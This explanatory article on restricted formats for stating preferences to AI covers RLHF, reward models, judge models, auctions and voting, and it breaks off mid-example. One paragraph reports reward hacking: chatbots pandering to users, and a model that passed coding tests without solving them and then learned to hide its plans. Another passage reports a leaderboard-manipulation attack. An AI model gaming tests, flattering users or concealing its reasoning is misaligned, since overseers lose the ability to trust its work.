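# Deliberately restricting the language humans use to state preferences to AI

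## What it means to restrict how people state preferences

People who build or use an artificial intelligence (AI) system have to tell it what they want. They can do this in ordinary prose, such as a request typed to a chatbot, or in a fixed format, by picking the better of two answers, giving a score, filling in a checklist, writing a mathematical function or a logical formula, or declaring in a programming language what a correct result looks like. A fixed format excludes most of what a person might otherwise have said, so some wishes cannot be expressed in it. Designers accept this because statements in a common format are easier to combine across many people, and because a machine can check behaviour against them.

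Chatbots have learned much of their manner from people choosing between two answers, one of the narrowest formats for feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and called such comparisons "a very limited way to provide feedback". It also described a tension in choosing a format, because people do better with expressive ways of communicating, while a learning algorithm needs input it can turn into an update. The word *overseer* covers everyone on the human side: the paid labeller, the designer, the user and the programmer.

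### From an intention to a behaviour

Every format involves the same chain of five links. The overseer has an intention and makes one of the statements the format permits. An interpreter, which may be a statistical model, a compiler or another AI system, turns that statement into something a computer can use, either an objective for the system to pursue or a test for it to pass. The final link is the system's behaviour.

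*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) formalises the middle of this chain. The paper is about robots, but its construction is general. It consists of a set of options C, from which the person chooses, and a "grounding function" ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. In a comparison, C contains two paths the robot could take, and ψ maps each to itself. When the person says "Do not go over the water", ψ maps the sentence to the paths that comply with it. For an off switch, C contains pressing the switch and leaving it alone, and ψ maps pressing it to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still. Together, C and ψ make up a *preference language*, which is the set of statements an overseer may make and the rule that gives each its meaning.

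Jeon and colleagues then assume that people choose roughly in line with what they value. The probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where r is the value the person places on a behaviour and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. A robot that observes the choice can use Bayes' rule to infer the values of r that would make it likely. If β is very large, the choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen behaviour must be worth at least as much as every alternative in C.

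*Expressiveness* is the range of intentions that a preference language can distinguish. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and the person may care about keeping off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal. The person sees two paths that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. The robot can now discard half of the possible weightings of these concerns, those on which crossing the rug is good, but it has learned nothing about the goal. Someone who cares a great deal about the goal and someone indifferent to it would have given the same answer. Comparing a path that reaches the goal with one that stops short would distinguish these two people, so the gap is in the single statement, not the language. The language itself falls short when no permitted statement or series of statements would distinguish two intentions.

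*Aggregation* means combining statements from many people or many cases into one objective. A thousand choices between the same two answers can be counted, but someone has to read and interpret a thousand paragraphs, and that person's judgment affects the result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreement about how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and points to voting as a way of managing it that people already accept. Voting uses a restricted preference language, because voters can express only what the ballot allows.

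### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

Once a statement has become a specification, an exact definition of the desired behaviour, there are two things to check. *Verification* checks that the behaviour satisfies the specification, and *validation* checks that the specification is what the overseer meant. Song and colleagues give the engineers' usual shorthand, which is "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation.

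A case that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, take from a textbook fits in two lines:

A robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible. It cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor, and cleans it up again.

The robot passes verification because no other behaviour cleans up more dirt, but it fails validation because the owner wanted a clean floor. Russell and colleagues add that proving more theorems cannot fix this. A proof about a system shows that its behaviour meets certain requirements if the environment meets certain assumptions. Proving the requirements themselves correct would take a second formal definition of what is desirable, and there is none.

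Such errors are hard to see even in very short specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that no element occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the flaw, and the repair was to change an "if" into an "if and only if". The check relied on examples of correct results, which have to come from someone who knows what the program is for. In Lahiri's view, the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is correct.

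### Rewards, human feedback and judge models

Several of the formats belong to *reinforcement learning*, which trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a number called the *reward*. Training adjusts the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to pick actions, to increase the total reward. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next stretch of text.

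A video game's score can serve as the reward for training an AI, but nobody has a formula for scoring answers to a medical question. Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) because they cannot write down a precise function for what people want, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to compose a good one. In RLHF, people judge answers that the model produces. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which interprets those judgments by learning from them to predict a numerical score for each answer. They most often use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. Developers then train the chatbot further to produce answers with high predicted scores.

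*Ordinal* judgments show which option is better, while *cardinal* judgments also show by how much. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines a comparison as one of three outcomes (better, worse or equal) and a rating as a number, in this case from 1 to 10. An ordinal judgment doesn't show how good either option is. As Lambert points out, the winning answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The strength of a preference can also be lost after people have stated it. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale that ran from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, but the developers reduced each mark to a binary choice before training the reward model.

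Metz and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the format of feedback while the underlying wishes stay the same. They took ten simulated control tasks, such as walking and driving, in which the true reward was known. From that reward they generated six kinds of artificial feedback, trained a separate reward model on each, and used those models to train agents. In three of the tasks, some formats produced agents as good as the expert ones. In others, every format did much worse than training on the true reward. Descriptions, which attach a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally did best, though demonstrations won in one swimming task. The format clearly matters, but the ranking is weaker evidence about people, because the descriptions contained averages computed from the true reward, which it seems doubtful a human overseer could supply.

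Optimisation pushes an AI to exploit whatever the interpreter got wrong. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured score while moving away from what the overseer wanted. Song and colleagues mention chatbots that learned to pander to users' opinions because training rewarded approval, and a model that wrote "let's hack" and then passed programming tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained that model to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them.

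Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers often leave interpretation to a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion or which of two outputs is better. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of a dental hygiene coach, notes that health applications now use such judges to score answers against expert-written criteria. It also cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time.

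Chance can inflate agreement figures like this. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models over 541,000 judgments and found that, in every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance. Judges that gave the same verdict on repeated runs were often severely biased by an answer's position on the page. The bias towards longer answers, which 2023 studies had found to be large, was close to zero in all 21 models.

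### A medical assistant as the running example

Suppose an overseer is responsible for an assistant that answers medical questions from the public, and has four wishes:

- Answers should be short.
- If a question points to a possible emergency, the answer should name it first.
- The assistant should state no dose without a source.
- A missed emergency is far worse than a long answer.

Suppose someone asks which antacid to take for heartburn and mentions that the pain runs down their left arm. The overseer would want the answer to open with a warning that this could be a heart attack and advice to call an ambulance. The answer can then cover antacids in one sentence, with a source for any dose.

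The wishes differ in kind. Brevity is a matter of degree. The wish about emergencies applies only to some questions and concerns the order of information within an answer. The wish about doses is a flat prohibition, so an assistant could comply perfectly by refusing to discuss medicines at all, which is the same failure as the vacuum cleaner's. The last wish is cardinal because it concerns how much worse one kind of failure is than another, but "far worse" doesn't specify whether one missed emergency outweighs a hundred long answers or a million.

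The same four wishes appear below in each format. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, each of which an answer either meets or fails. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or within a time limit. A *typed specification* declares what kinds of data a program may take in and return, and what must be true of that data.

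| Format | Sample statement from the overseer |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Answer A is better than answer B. |
| Rating | This answer gets 7 out of 10. |
| Rubric | Names the possible emergency in the first sentence: 10 points. |
| Reward function | Reward = −1000 for a missed emergency, −0.01 for each word. |
| Temporal logic | Always, after a question with an emergency sign, no other advice comes before the warning. |
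| Typed specification | Every Dose consists of an amount and a source. |
| Free prose | Keep it brief, but if it could be an emergency, start with that. |

### The trade-off as a claim to test

The less a format lets overseers state, the easier their statements may be to combine and check, and the more of their intentions may be lost. This tradeoff is an empirical claim that may hold for some formats in the table and fail for others. The best-known earlier version comes from knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with storing facts so that a program can draw conclusions from them.

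Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argued that correct reasoning gets harder as a language becomes more expressive. At one extreme is first-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". No algorithm can decide in every case whether one first-order sentence follows from others. Without "all" and "some", the problem becomes solvable, but the worst cases still appear to take an unreasonable amount of time. At the other extreme is an ordinary database. A program can find how many courses a computer science department offers by counting rows in a table. Counting works because the table cannot hold a statement such as "course 148 or course 149, or both, belongs to computer science". If the language allowed such statements, the program would have to reason through cases.

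On this account, expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". In prose, the medical overseer can write "far worse" without giving a rate of exchange, but the reward function in the table requires a number. Levesque and Brachman did not think using English would avoid the difficulty, since any language that can express everything first-order logic can will run into it too.

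A companion paper, *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984), shows that adding one operator to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. Brachman and Levesque studied a small language for describing categories, such as a person whose every child is a doctor, and asked how long a computer needs to decide whether one description covers another. One operator in the language narrows a relation, so that "child" can become "male child". Without this operator, their procedure finishes in time proportional to the square of the length of the descriptions. With it, the task is co-NP-complete, which means computer scientists strongly believe that any procedure's running time will grow explosively in the worst cases. They called this a "computational cliff". Adding two other operators instead, for "at least n" and for chains such as "child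 of a child", does not cause this jump. Running time therefore depends on which distinctions a language allows, and a designer cannot estimate it from how rich the language looks.

The old theorems about worst-case running time apply to some preference formats more than others. They apply fairly directly to temporal logic and typed specifications, which require deduction. For comparisons and rubrics they are closer to an analogy, because designers hope those formats will make preferences easy to count and reliable to learn from, and the theorems measure neither.

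The original argument also met resistance from Doyle and Patil (1991). In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, they drew on long experience with one restricted system and concluded that the restrictions had defeated its purpose. When users could not define a concept in the language, some entered it as an unexplained primitive, which the system could not classify, so its fast classification became less useful. Others built their own mechanisms outside the language, different ones for each application, which made the reasoning intractable again. Doyle and Patil wanted designers to judge a language by its overall usefulness, with worst-case speed as only one factor.

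Something like this workaround is standard practice in RLHF. A labeller's recorded statement is a click, but Lambert reports that the buyer and seller of the data first agree on detailed written instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The medical overseer's rule about sources for doses would presumably go in these instructions. It would then affect the reward model only through the labellers' choices, and only to the extent that they had read and followed the instructions.

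## Why limiting what people can say sometimes improves results

Doyle and Patil described users who worked around a restricted language because it kept them from stating something true. Economists who study auctions and voting also worry that what people state depends on what they hope to get. A format that lets bidders say more also gives them more ways to mislead, or to settle into a pattern of bids that leaves the seller with no revenue. A narrower format can therefore produce a better result, even when statements in a richer format would be just as easy to combine and check.

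### Mechanisms and simplifications

A *mechanism* consists of a *message space* for each participant, which is the set of statements that person may make, and a fixed rule that turns every combination of statements into an outcome, including any payments. In an election, the statements are ballots and the rule is the method of counting them.

A full report of someone's preferences can be absurdly long. Milgrom (2009), in *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design*, gives the example of a US government auction of 1,132 radio licences, where a full report would put a value on every combination of licences, or 2^1132 numbers. Economists long had a reason not to worry about which messages participants could send, because any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also come from one in which participants report their full preferences and have no reason to lie. But this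 result, known as the revelation principle, doesn't account for the length of the reports, and it guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, so there may also be bad ones.

An *equilibrium* here is a set of messages, one from each participant, such that nobody could get a better outcome by changing only their own. A *simplification* keeps the rule that turns messages into outcomes but lets participants choose from fewer messages. This removes any equilibrium that used a forbidden message. It can also create new equilibria, because a participant who would have switched to a better message may no longer be able to send it.

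A simplified mechanism is *tight* if each of its equilibria is also an equilibrium of the original mechanism. Milgrom (2010), in *Simplified mechanisms with an application to sponsored-search auctions*, showed that a condition called *outcome closure* guarantees tightness. It holds if, when all other participants send permitted messages, each participant can use a permitted message to reach, or come as close as they like to, any outcome they could reach with an unrestricted message.

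When permitted messages can match outcomes exactly, the proof that outcome closure implies tightness is short. Suppose some set of messages is an equilibrium of the simplified mechanism but not of the original. Then some participant could get a better outcome by sending a different message in the original mechanism. Everyone else is sending permitted messages, so by outcome closure this participant also has a permitted message that does equally well. They would gain by switching to it, which contradicts the assumption that the messages are an equilibrium of the simplified mechanism. Milgrom's full theorem extends this to near-equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than some small amount.

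Perez-Richet proved the converse in *A Note on the Tight Simplification of Mechanisms* for the case where participants may have any continuous preferences over outcomes. Suppose a restriction prevents one participant from reaching some outcome, that participant cares only about that outcome, and everyone else is indifferent. Nobody has a reason to change what they say under the restriction, so the participants are in equilibrium. But the participant who wants the blocked outcome would change their message if the designer lifted the restriction.

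### One bid or two in an advertising auction

Search engines auction the advertising positions next to their results. Suppose there are two positions, the top one bringing 10 clicks a day and the second 5. Three advertisers value them as follows.

| Advertiser | Value of a click | Top position | Second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $4 | $40 | $20 |
| Birch | $3 | $30 | $15 |
| Cedar | $1 | $10 | $5 |

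In the first auction, each advertiser can make a separate bid for each position. The search engine sells the top position to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid, then sells the second position the same way to the remaining advertisers. Ash bids $40 for the top position only, Birch bids $15 for the second only, and Cedar doesn't bid. Ash and Birch each win the position they bid on and pay nothing, because nobody else bid on it.

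This is an equilibrium. Ash already has the best position for free. Birch could take the top position only by paying $40 for something worth $30 to it, and Cedar would have to pay $40 for a position worth $10 to it or $15 for one worth $5. Cedar could make the others pay by placing losing bids, but it would gain nothing from doing so. If placing a bid costs even a little, Cedar has a reason not to place them. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) reports that no equilibrium with positive revenue survives in that case.

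Now suppose each advertiser states a single amount per click that applies to both positions. The highest bidder gets the top position, the next gets the second, and each pays the next-lower bid for every click. Birch can no longer compete for the second position without also bidding for the top one, so its bid sets Ash's price. If Birch bid under $1, Cedar would outbid it and make a profit, so Ash pays at least $1 for each of its 10 clicks. The same reasoning applies to whichever advertiser loses, so every equilibrium brings in at least $10 a day. In one equilibrium, the bids are $4, $2 and $1, Ash pays $20 and Birch pays $5.

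Outcome closure holds in the single-bid auction because, when the other advertisers make single bids, an advertiser can get any position by placing its own bid at the right point in the order, and the price depends only on what the others bid. The restriction therefore removes the zero-price equilibria without adding new equilibria.

The restriction in this example helps only the search engine. Ash is on top and Birch is second in both equilibria above, so the only change is that $25 a day moves from the advertisers to the search engine. The search engine can also earn very little under such a restriction. Dütting and colleagues constructed cases with three advertisers and three positions in which the single-bid auction has an equilibrium with revenue as close to zero as one likes, even though an auction with full and truthful bids would have earned a large sum.

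### What the missing bid costs

A single bid per click works well if a click is worth the same wherever the advertisement appears. But some advertisers do better in the middle of the page, because people who click there are more likely to buy. To appear there, an advertiser has to bid between two rivals, and no single bid will do that reliably if the rivals' bids vary.

In *Methodology for Designing Reasonably Expressive Mechanisms with Application to Ad Auctions*, Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm proved that for some preferences the single-bid auction achieves an arbitrarily small share of the possible welfare, the total value participants get from the outcome. Their proof builds on their earlier general theorem, for which they measured expressiveness by how many outcomes a participant can choose between as the other participants' circumstances change. They showed that in any setting, there are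 preferences for which a one-step increase in this measure raises the best achievable welfare by an arbitrarily large amount.

They also simulated auctions with four advertisers, some wanting the top position and others a middle one. The single-bid auction lost more than 30% of the possible welfare when a sale was worth little compared with the cost of clicks, and about 10% when a sale was worth much more. Adding one extra bid, for the top position alone, raised welfare to nearly 100% of what was possible in all of these runs.

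These figures assume that advertisers bid in whatever way maximises total welfare. Real bidders could only do worse, which strengthens the case against the single bid but makes the two-bid result a best case. When Benisch and colleagues simulated advertisers who followed a simple bidding habit, with the value-seeking ones preferring the middle position, the two-bid auction reached about 85% and the single-bid auction less than 75%. The preferences were synthetic, so the size of the loss in a real market is uncertain, but one well-chosen extra message seems to recover much of it.

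### What participants know about each other

Milgrom argues for fewer messages and Benisch and colleagues argue for more, and both arguments are correct. Dütting and colleagues traced the difference to what each assumes participants know. Milgrom assumes that advertisers know how much the ad positions are worth to their rivals, whereas Benisch and colleagues' theory of expressiveness allows for participants who don't.

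In the example, Birch has to bid at least $1 to keep Cedar out. If Cedar bids $1, Birch also has to bid no more than $2.50, because otherwise Ash would do better to drop into second place. Birch can't find this range without knowing the others' values. Dütting and colleagues proved that with three or more advertisers and two or more positions, the single-bid auction has no efficient equilibrium that holds whatever the others' values turn out to be.

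The advertisers need the same knowledge to arrive at zero prices. If they lack it and a position's value is proportional to its clicks, the fully expressive truthful auction charges the normal prices in every efficient equilibrium that holds whatever the others' values are, so the restriction has much less to prevent.

In auctions where people bid on packages of items, the effect of limiting bids also depends on what bidders know about each other. With 20 items, there are over a million possible packages. Dütting and colleagues showed that if five bidders know each other's values, limiting each to five non-zero bids leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. If the bidders know nothing about each other, limits on packages can make the result much worse. For example, if 20 bidders each want a different one of the 20 items, but the auctioneer sells the items only in five fixed blocks, at most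 five bidders can get what they want.

### Ballots and single-peaked preferences

Voting has no prices, and problems arise even when everyone states their preferences honestly. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too; the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking may always prevail.

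Majority voting fails on consistency. Suppose three overseers of the medical assistant are choosing a standard length for its answers.

| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Short | Medium | Long |
| Bo | Medium | Long | Short |
| Cy | Long | Short | Medium |

Ada and Cy prefer short to medium, Ada and Bo prefer medium to long, and Bo and Cy prefer long to short. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

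Cy's ranking is unusual because Cy likes both extremes better than the middle. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied what happens when nobody has such a ranking. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line, each person has a favourite point, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from that point. If Cy's ranking were long, medium, short, medium would beat both other options by two votes to one. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. If the rule is to choose the middle of the stated favourites, nobody gains by lying about theirs. Cy could change the result only by claiming to want something short, which would move it further from long, Cy's real favourite.

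### Restricting statements and assuming preferences

Black's result depends on people's actual preferences, which restricting the ballot doesn't change. A designer can make every ballot look single-peaked even when the preferences behind it are not. Suppose the form asks each overseer only for a favourite answer length, and the count picks the middle one. Ada writes short, Bo medium and Cy long, so medium wins and no cycle appears in the records. But if Cy's real ranking is the one in the table, two of the three overseers would still prefer short answers to medium ones.

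Protection against lying also disappears. Medium is Cy's last choice and short is the second, so Cy gains by writing "short" instead of "long", which makes short the middle answer. The form is the same as before, but the assumption about preferences that made honesty safe no longer holds.

The advertising auction also combines a restriction with an assumption. Limiting each advertiser to a single bid removes the zero-price equilibria if every advertiser values a higher position more than a lower one. Preserving the efficient outcome requires the stronger assumption that each advertiser's value for a position is proportional to the clicks it brings. The losses that Benisch and colleagues found come from advertisers who meet neither assumption.

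### When labellers have a reason to mislead

Companies pay most RLHF labellers for their judgments, and the labellers may never use the resulting chatbot. They have a reason to work fast but, unlike bidders or voters, little reason to steer the outcome. Their answers may have a more basic problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that responses to complex and value-laden questions often reflect no real preference. If so, rules that reward honesty can't improve those responses, because the labellers have no preference to report.

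According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators start to answer strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers. They also seem to need a stake in the result, as users have when their ratings shape a product they rely on, or as a campaign group has when it wants a chatbot to favour its views. Developers also find these people the hardest to supervise. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that the usual checks on hired labellers (contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers) are not feasible for anonymous users.

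Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what one person with a stake in the outcome could do. In their model, each labeller compares pairs of outputs, the developer infers from these comparisons how much each labeller values each feature, and the system picks the output with the highest total score. Their smallest example has two labellers and two features, which for the medical assistant could be brevity and warnings. One labeller cares only about brevity and the other only about warnings. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warnings.

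If both labellers are honest, A has a total of 1 and B has 3/4, so the system chooses A. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warnings as much as they like brevity. A then scores 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 on that labeller's reported weights, so its total falls to 1/2. B still has 3/4, so the system chooses B. The value to the first labeller rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

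Restricting both labellers to saying "this one is better" did not prevent this, because a long series of comparisons can convey false weights as easily as true ones.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method *strategyproof* if no labeller can ever gain by answering falsely. They proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a voting rule with three or more possible winners must always follow one fixed voter if nobody can ever gain by lying. Suppose a method always follows the first of ten labellers. That labeller's favourite option may be worthless to the other nine, while the option those nine like best is the first labeller's close second choice. The method then produces about a tenth of the value available.

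Their way around this limit is for the developer to estimate each labeller's weights separately and, as with the middle voter, take the median weight for each feature. The developer also allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. A labeller who exaggerates a liking for brevity no longer shifts the total, because the median stays on the same side of zero. Labellers can still gain something by lying, but the gain shrinks as each one supplies more comparisons, provided that those comparisons cover the possible behaviours well.

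This guarantee also assumes that the system can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. A medical assistant can't quite do that, since adding a warning makes its answer longer. All of these results are theorems about a simplified model, and they don't show how often real labellers lie.

Companies have a clearer motive to manipulate public rankings of AI models, because they care where their own models place. On LMArena, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes an attack that needs no dishonest votes. The manipulator finds the language in which a chosen model ranks highest against its rivals and submits many prompts in that language. The researchers simulated this by adding up to 10,000 copies of real votes, about 10% of the dataset. The attack works because visitors can choose which questions to ask, even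 though their verdict is limited to a choice between two answers. If someone later reuses those prompts to test other models, the bias carries over.

It is harder to say whether Milgrom's theorem applies to preference data. An auctioneer can write down the rule that maps bids to outcomes, but in RLHF the outcome is the behaviour of a trained model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a reward model can combine preferences in a desirable way without the resulting policy doing so. Outcome closure can't readily be checked across an entire training run.

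Suppose labellers can give an answer between one and four points, and two of them give answer A one point each. A third can overturn them by giving answer B four points. If the developer reduces every mark to a simple choice, as in the early Anthropic work, the third labeller can no longer make B win, so outcome closure fails and A's victory becomes a new equilibrium. This improves the result if the third labeller was exaggerating. But if the four points were sincere because only B mentioned a possible heart attack, the restriction has discarded the most important thing anyone had to say. Researchers measure this kind of loss as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility achieved.

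## Pairwise comparisons as a preference language

A developer who records only which of two options a person prefers usually turns those choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From choices to scores

Take the question about heartburn and pain down the left arm, and three possible answers. Answer A opens with the warning about a heart attack and then covers antacids in one sentence. Answer B covers antacids first and ends with the warning. Answer C covers only antacids. If r stands for an answer's score, the chance that a labeller picks A over B is:

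P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a labeller prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1.10 more than B, the chance is 75%, and a lead of 2.20 makes it 90%. The difference in scores can also be calculated from the chance, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Suppose labellers judge each pair 100 times.

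| Pair | Choices | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75 to 25 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B against C | 75 to 25 | 3 | 1.10 |
| A against C | 90 to 10 | 9 | 2.20 |

If C's score is set to 0, B's score is 1.10 and A's is 2.20. The last row is consistent with the other two because 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20.

Real choices rarely add up this neatly, so developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For any set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each choice. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood*, and developers maximise its logarithm, the sum of log P(winner over loser) over all the choices. If A, B and C have equal scores, each of the 300 choices has a probability of one half and the log-likelihood is −207.9. Scores of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 raise it to −145.0, and no other gaps between the scores give a higher value.

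Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collects repeated judgments like these. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a count of 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons there, with an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In the data for a reward model, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so its odds of winning can't be estimated from how often it wins. Developers therefore train a neural network to score answers from the text of the question and answer, and adjust it to raise the same likelihood over the whole dataset. The network has to combine evidence from similar answers, for example by learning that answers with a warning near the start usually beat answers with one near the end.

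### What a choice leaves out

The medical overseer can turn each of the four wishes into a choice, but something drops out each time.

| Wish | As a comparison | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers should be short | 40 words beat 200 words with the same content | How short is short enough |
| Name a possible emergency first | A beats B | That the order was the reason |
| No dose without a source | A sourced dose beats an unsourced one | That an unsourced dose is never acceptable |
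| A missed emergency is far worse than a long answer | A long answer with the warning beats a short one without it | How much worse |

If A is also shorter than B, choosing A is equally good evidence that the overseer prefers shorter answers. The overseer could separate the two reasons by comparing answers of equal length that differ only in where the warning appears. A series of well-chosen pairs can therefore convey a reason that a single choice can't, but labellers usually have to judge whatever pairs the chatbot happened to produce. They could also be asked to write down their reasons, though that has its own drawbacks.

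Comparisons capture the rule about doses less well. If both answers give a dose without a source, the overseer still has to pick one, and the click looks the same as a choice between two good answers. Scores don't help either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. Labellers normally compare answers to the same question, so each question can have a different constant. A score of 2.20 therefore doesn't show that an answer is good, and a developer can't pick a cut-off below which the assistant should stay silent.

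In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) let labellers choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad for a preference between them to be meaningful. They left those verdicts out of the training data. Bradley–Terry training can't use them because they give no information about the difference between the two answers' scores. The researchers' best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test, and they warn against interpreting a score without comparing it to those of other answers to the same question.

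Cycles are a different kind of loss because labellers can state them, as Ada, Bo and Cy did when their majority preferred short to medium, medium to long and long to short. The cycle disappears when the developer turns the choices into scores, since no three scores can match all three preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) avoids this by keeping a preference for each pair. Its method starts from the chatbot's usual answers and repeatedly moves to answers that people tend to prefer to the current one. Koriyama and Liang proved that the first step gives nearly the same result as ordinary RLHF when cycles are weak, and that cycles begin to affect the result at the second step.

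### Reading strength from inconsistency

A single choice doesn't show how strongly a labeller prefers one option to another, but the 300 choices in the table produced a gap in value of 2.20 between A and C and only 1.10 between A and B. The sizes of these gaps come entirely from labellers' inconsistency, because Bradley–Terry treats a pair that splits people 75 to 25 as closer in value than one that splits them 90 to 10. If the only data were 100 choices between A and C, and A won all of them, no finite gap would fit best, because the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew.

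Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that consistency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, just as they will prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. The formula gives both pairs the same gap in score because people split the same way on each.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, and that is enough if a chatbot writes several answers to one question and returns the highest-scoring one. But training changes a model's behaviour on every question at once, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons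 without a separate reward model. The average improved, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than they started.

It has been proved that no method using only ordinal choices, which show which answer an overseer prefers but not by how much, can always find the best model available to the developer. Suppose one model corrects a critical medical error, which an overseer values at 100, and a rival gives slightly better answers to two other questions, which the overseer values at 0.2 each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons, even though the first model is far better for this overseer. A second overseer who cared equally about all three questions would make the same choices but would be better served by the rival. Any method that uses only these choices must therefore fail one of the two overseers.

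The theorem assumes that each choice accurately reflects what one overseer prefers. Bradley–Terry avoids the theorem's result only by adding the assumption that people become more consistent as the stakes rise. The spelling example contradicts that assumption.

Comparisons could express the missing exchange rate if the overseer chose between whole assistants. One assistant might miss an emergency once in 10,000 answers, while the other misses none but writes 50 extra words every time. Repeating the choice with different numbers would narrow down how bad the overseer considers a missed emergency relative to extra words. But nobody can read 10,000 answers for each choice, so someone would have to summarise each assistant's behaviour first.

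As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments, and the labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This shows that the amounts were more than noise, but it is weaker evidence that they measure importance, because the model was tested on the same kind of amounts it was trained on, and the labellers never had to spend any money.

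### When labellers overlook the difference

People can also be inconsistent because they didn't notice what separates two answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with a small change to Bradley–Terry, in which the log odds of a choice are

η + β · Δ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the labeller would find between the two answers after thinking carefully, and β is how strongly that difference affects the choice, given how attentive the labeller is. The term η covers any bias towards one answer that is unrelated to Δ, such as one caused by its position on the screen.

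A 50–50 split among raters can mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better and hardly anyone noticed why. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value. A fluent answer that recommends a dangerous dose can therefore score nearly as high as a safe one.

If β is the same for every pair, it stretches or shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which is harmless. If it varies, the scores can come out in the wrong order even when most labellers choose correctly on every pair. Suppose C now opens with a general line about seeing a doctor, and hurried labellers mistake it for the warning that opens A. B's warning is in a red box, so its absence from C is obvious. With numbers from Xing's example, the choices might look like this.

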